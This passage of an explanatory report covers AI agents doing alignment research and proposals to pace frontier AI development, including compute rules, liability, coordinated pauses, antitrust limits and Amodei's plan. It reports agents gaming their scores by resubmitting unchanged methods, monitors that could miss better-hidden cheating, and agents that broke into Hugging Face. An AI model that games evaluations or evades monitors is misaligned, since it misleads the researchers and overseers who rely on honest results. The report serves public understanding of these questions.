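The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

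share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model went from 60% to 80%, for example, the method closed half of the gap. The study combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another gives a combined score of 20%, rather than 42.5%. The study also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

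The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

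At the study's price of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The contest favored the agents, though. They could see their scores and try again, while each researcher submitted an idea without being able to improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can search cheaply through many possible fixes, but not that they have better research judgment than people.

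The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported as its best was flagged. The monitoring also relied on Claude, and an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have gone undetected.

In a smaller test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The score covers just the ten faults, so it doesn't mean the early version was nearly ready for release. An outside group couldn't have run this test without Anthropic's permission, because the early version was not public.

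### What extra staff and AI can speed up

Agents are most useful when a fault is already known, a test for it exists and each attempt is quick. They can also search the literature and read far more records of agents' actions than people could. Extra staff let an institute test several models at once, or investigate an incident without postponing other work.

None of this helps much when a single experiment is slow. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, researchers running one test at a time could complete about 120 in a year. With half-hour training runs, they could complete that many in two and a half days. More chips allow more tests at once, but each round still takes three days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Agents also can't optimise against a fault that nobody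 has noticed.

Public deliberation has a different limit, which is the time people need to make up their minds. AI can translate and summarise a proposal and sort thousands of comments, and more staff can hold meetings in more places, but people still need that time. If AI agents debated the proposal on the public's behalf in an afternoon, officials would have only a prediction of what the public might decide.

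## Proposals to slow or coordinate development

Developers need chips, money and experienced researchers, so a government that wanted AI to advance more slowly could restrict any of the three. It could also let competitors agree to slow down together, so that none of them falls behind the others. Each approach has supporters, and developers could get around each one to some extent.

### Limits and reporting on compute

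Compute is easier to monitor than money or researchers. According to BestHub, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 compulsory outside testing for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Governments could block a dangerous model, and fines would depend on worldwide revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them.

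Rules like these delay a model only for as long as the tests take, and their main benefit is earlier notice. A cap on compute, by contrast, would slow training itself. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Developers could get around a cap by training in another country or by distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). They would also try harder to find methods that need less compute.

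Companies can game reporting rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He doesn't know how a law could define a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

### Liability and insurance

If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, investors and insurers have a reason to ask about safety before they commit money. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, so that a developer that failed to take reasonable care would be liable even if it had complied with an AI law. Zvi agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

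Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and another month of testing would halve that chance. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage would save $500 million on average by waiting. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was about $6.75 billion a month, so the delay would save it money overall only if it cost less than about 7% of a month's revenue. Developers have even less financial reason to wait if victims will struggle to prove which model harmed them, or if the damage could exceed the company's total assets.

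Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for some of the risk before anything went wrong. But insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on, and a developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

### Rules for researchers

Governments could hire some of the people who build frontier models, or make them wait before joining a competitor. Public hiring would probably help testing more than it would slow the companies, because few researchers would accept the pay. A compulsory wait would slow the spread of methods, but a company could still get them by licensing another company's technology.

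Developers can't arrange such limits among themselves without risking antitrust action. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's staff.

Researchers already have some influence through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this approach but worries that some applicants may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

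Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton quit Anthropic around the start of September, and Benton said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

### Agreements to pause

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how competing AI developers could pause work together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work, and the others would be told so that they could pause similar work. They would then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

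The paper describes four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- They all use one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires both the tests and the pause.

All four depend on tests that detect the danger, and a developer could evade them by training in secret or choosing easy tests. The single auditor makes cheating harder because it sees every developer's results.

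### Competition law

AI developers may break competition law if they agree with each other to delay a release, though each can legally decide to delay on its own. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they sell. The EU has a similar ban. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to release a better model before July, customers would have less to choose from and both companies might be able to charge more.

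Good intentions are a weak defence in American antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that engineers should not compete on price, because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. Regulators also have reason to distrust agreements about the speed of new technology, because in the 1960s the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled.

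Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Competitors may lobby the government together, and Congress has loosened the rules for joint research and for organisations that write standards. The first version of coordinated pausing also carries little risk, provided that each company really decides alone. Under the fourth, the law would require companies to pause, so they wouldn't need an agreement. The second and third versions carry the most legal risk.

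*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an exemption from competition law for work on AI safety. A narrower exemption already exists in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence in competition cases if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would work. Medical suppliers used Section 708 during the Covid pandemic. Using it for AI would require a willing president. An exemption drawn too broadly could also let companies fix prices.

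### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter soon had more than 1,300 signatures, by Willison's count. The signatories include Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

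The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow development if necessary, rather than for a slowdown now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They say that no single company can risk holding back (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter therefore suggests that executives and researchers agreed on a modest request that required no immediate sacrifice from their companies, and it is poor evidence of a staff revolt.

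Anthropic had already said in June that it would bring governments, researchers and competitors together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Some academics thought the alarm was exaggerated. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern in AI writing more code, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Five months later, METR published an estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which gives the worry more support.

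### Amodei's September essay

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and said that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of models could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

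Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether the developer kept its promises. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step makes the other two easier, because a company is more likely to hold back if somebody can verify that its competitors are holding back too.

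Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Today's models give researchers much more to study. He would use "an extra year or two" to make models safer before they reach critical abilities. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* adds that society could use the time for other precautions, such as better security at biological laboratories.

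Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but also said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### What had happened by December

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, November 30, 2026). The table compares the main proposals with what had happened by early December.

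| Proposal | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI; Zvi says the access falls short of an employee's |
| More time for safety before training | Anthropic's next pretraining run moved from November to January at the earliest |
| A wait before new models help build their successors | 14 days on trial at Anthropic; 60–90 days proposed as law |
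| Limits shared by developers in democracies | Amodei is asking for legislation |
| Coordination with China | An incident hotline and plans for further talks |

Anthropic says it wants the extra weeks to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

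Zvi explains that evaluators get too little access partly because developers have trade secrets to protect. An employee who leaks a training method can be sued or dismissed, but an evaluator who visits several developers might accidentally give away secrets.

Amodei also asked Congress for a law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them: risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period for self-improvement, and safety thresholds a developer must meet before going further.

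Some critics consider this much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, and more than 50,000 people had signed it by the time AI Safety Newsletter described it. A ban would remove much of the reason to race, but lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, and other countries would have to agree.

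### How much a waiting period would slow research

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could not use a newly trained frontier model to help build more powerful models for the first 60 to 90 days. During that time, researchers would study the new model and keep using the previous one for their work.

If models keep improving by 14 points a year on the Epoch index, as they have recently, waiting 90 days means working with a model about 3.5 points weaker than the best available. Anthropic engineers' reports imply that each point adds about 9% to their productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers implies 2–4%. A 90-day wait would therefore lower productivity by between 7% and 26%. Anthropic's 14-day version would lower it by 1–5%.

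The wait would matter more if AI systems could build their successors without people. A 90-day wait would limit them to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26, however quickly they worked.

A company could weaken the rule by deciding that a model doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic also exempts safety work. A model that helps researchers understand why another model fails may also help them make that other model more capable. Embedded evaluators could catch the obvious abuses.

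### Acting alone

On November 19, the day its shares began trading, Anthropic published a message from Amodei. He promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control. He also said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reports.

Anthropic had submitted the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to regulators 24 days earlier. Zvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also says Anthropic presents AI that builds better AI as the core of its business plan, without which it would lose to its rivals.

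The wording quoted in the press only partly supports Zvi's reading. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes the company's warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. Anthropic is telling investors that acting alone could put it at a disadvantage, but it doesn't say it will refuse to accept that disadvantage, so the stronger claim rests on Zvi's interpretation.

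Anthropic has since postponed its pretraining run by six weeks without waiting for OpenAI or Google, which goes beyond what Zvi expected. That is still far short of "as long as is necessary", and the promise will be properly tested only if Anthropic is dissatisfied in January and a competitor is ahead. Delays are expensive for Anthropic, which earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old.

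Ordinary shareholders can't force Amodei to hurry. According to Zvi, the founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. But the company still has to pay for $70.7 billion of compute and other commitments by September 2027.

### How much lead there is to spend

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's republished report *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

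These estimates are compatible, because Amodei's figure is an upper limit and several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China may be only about four months behind on Epoch's measure. Benchmarks could understate the gap, because developers who are behind can train on the leading models' answers and prepare for well-known tests.

Suppose the leaders slow down to a fraction s of their normal speed, and the followers move at a fraction f of theirs. If both normally advance equally fast, the time that the leaders gain before the followers catch up is:

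delay gained = lead × (1 − s) / (f − s)

If the leaders go at half speed and nobody else slows, the delay equals their lead, so a four-month lead would delay development by four months and a 12-month lead by 12 months. But followers learn a lot by copying the leaders. If having less to copy cut the followers' speed to three-quarters of normal, the delay would double, to eight or 24 months.

Amodei's extra year or two is therefore possible only if the lead is long or the followers slow down substantially. With a four-month lead, gaining even one year would require the followers to slow to two-thirds of their normal speed. The leaders would have used up their whole lead by then, and most governments would want to end the slowdown earlier.

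### The argument from national rivalry

Supporters of racing argue that the country with the best AI will gain military and economic power over the others, and that an American slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The argument for racing is strongest if AI comes to do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly and become permanent.

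Amodei accepts much of this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he described an alliance of democracies protected by export controls in an earlier essay. He opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, especially if it restricts exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and stops foreign companies from copying American models through distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures.

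Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and he is less worried that China would go on to push the frontier much further. Speed can also be self-defeating, because if a developer trains a powerful model before it can protect the files, a foreign government could steal them and immediately have the finished model. Part of Anthropic's six-week delay is meant to prevent this.

Export controls may make China less willing to cooperate. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down to preserve an American lead. Although rivalry is a good reason not to stop alone for two years, it is a much weaker reason to refuse a few more weeks of testing.

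### The White House accord and talks with China

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and *Forbes*. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to using embedded evaluators.

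Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. None of those measures limits how fast a company trains models, though auditors could make a later agreement easier to verify. Trump vowed that same day never to "stifle" AI. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", *Gizmodo* reported. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

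The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Reuters and Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. A joint limit on training would require much more trust, because each side would need a way to check the other's data centres.

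### Compute stored up during a pause

If training stopped but chip factories kept working, developers would have far more compute when they resumed. At 2.5-fold growth a year, capacity would be about six times as large after a two-year pause. If researchers also made their methods three times as efficient each year, effective compute would be 56 times as large. With Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454, the first model after the pause could have a time horizon about six times as long as the last one before it, and people would have had no weaker models in between to learn from.

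During a two-year pause in training, developers could use their chips to serve customers, but they could quickly move them back to training. Orders for new capacity would probably fall as revenue from ageing models declined, but deliveries would continue for much of the pause because developers order 12 to 18 months ahead.

A government could reduce the jump in training after a pause by limiting new data centres during the pause, or by letting training grow only in steps afterwards. The objection matters little for a delay like Anthropic's, because capacity growing 2.5-fold a year rises by only about 11% in six weeks. It also applies less to a speed limit, under which models keep improving gradually.

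### Whether the rules protect the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would favour companies that can afford many lawyers, and that the leading companies could help write the rules and then use them to keep others out. OpenAI helped word the July letter, which gives his suspicion some support.

Amodei proposes exempting smaller companies, as laws in California and New York do for some duties when annual revenue is below $500 million. But according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. A company just above the threshold would also spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than the leaders. If audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of its revenue, compared with about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

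A speed limit has nearly the opposite effect, because it holds back the leading companies and gives others time to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have more to lose from a 90-day wait than a new company. The objection is therefore more convincing against expensive paperwork than against pacing, unless the law also restricts the open-weight models that smaller companies build on. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated banning such models.

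Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also criticizes Amodei for saying a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A government that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and the White House's removal of a testing director after four days makes this easy to imagine. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons for blocking a model and let developers appeal to a court, with the model held back until the judge decides.
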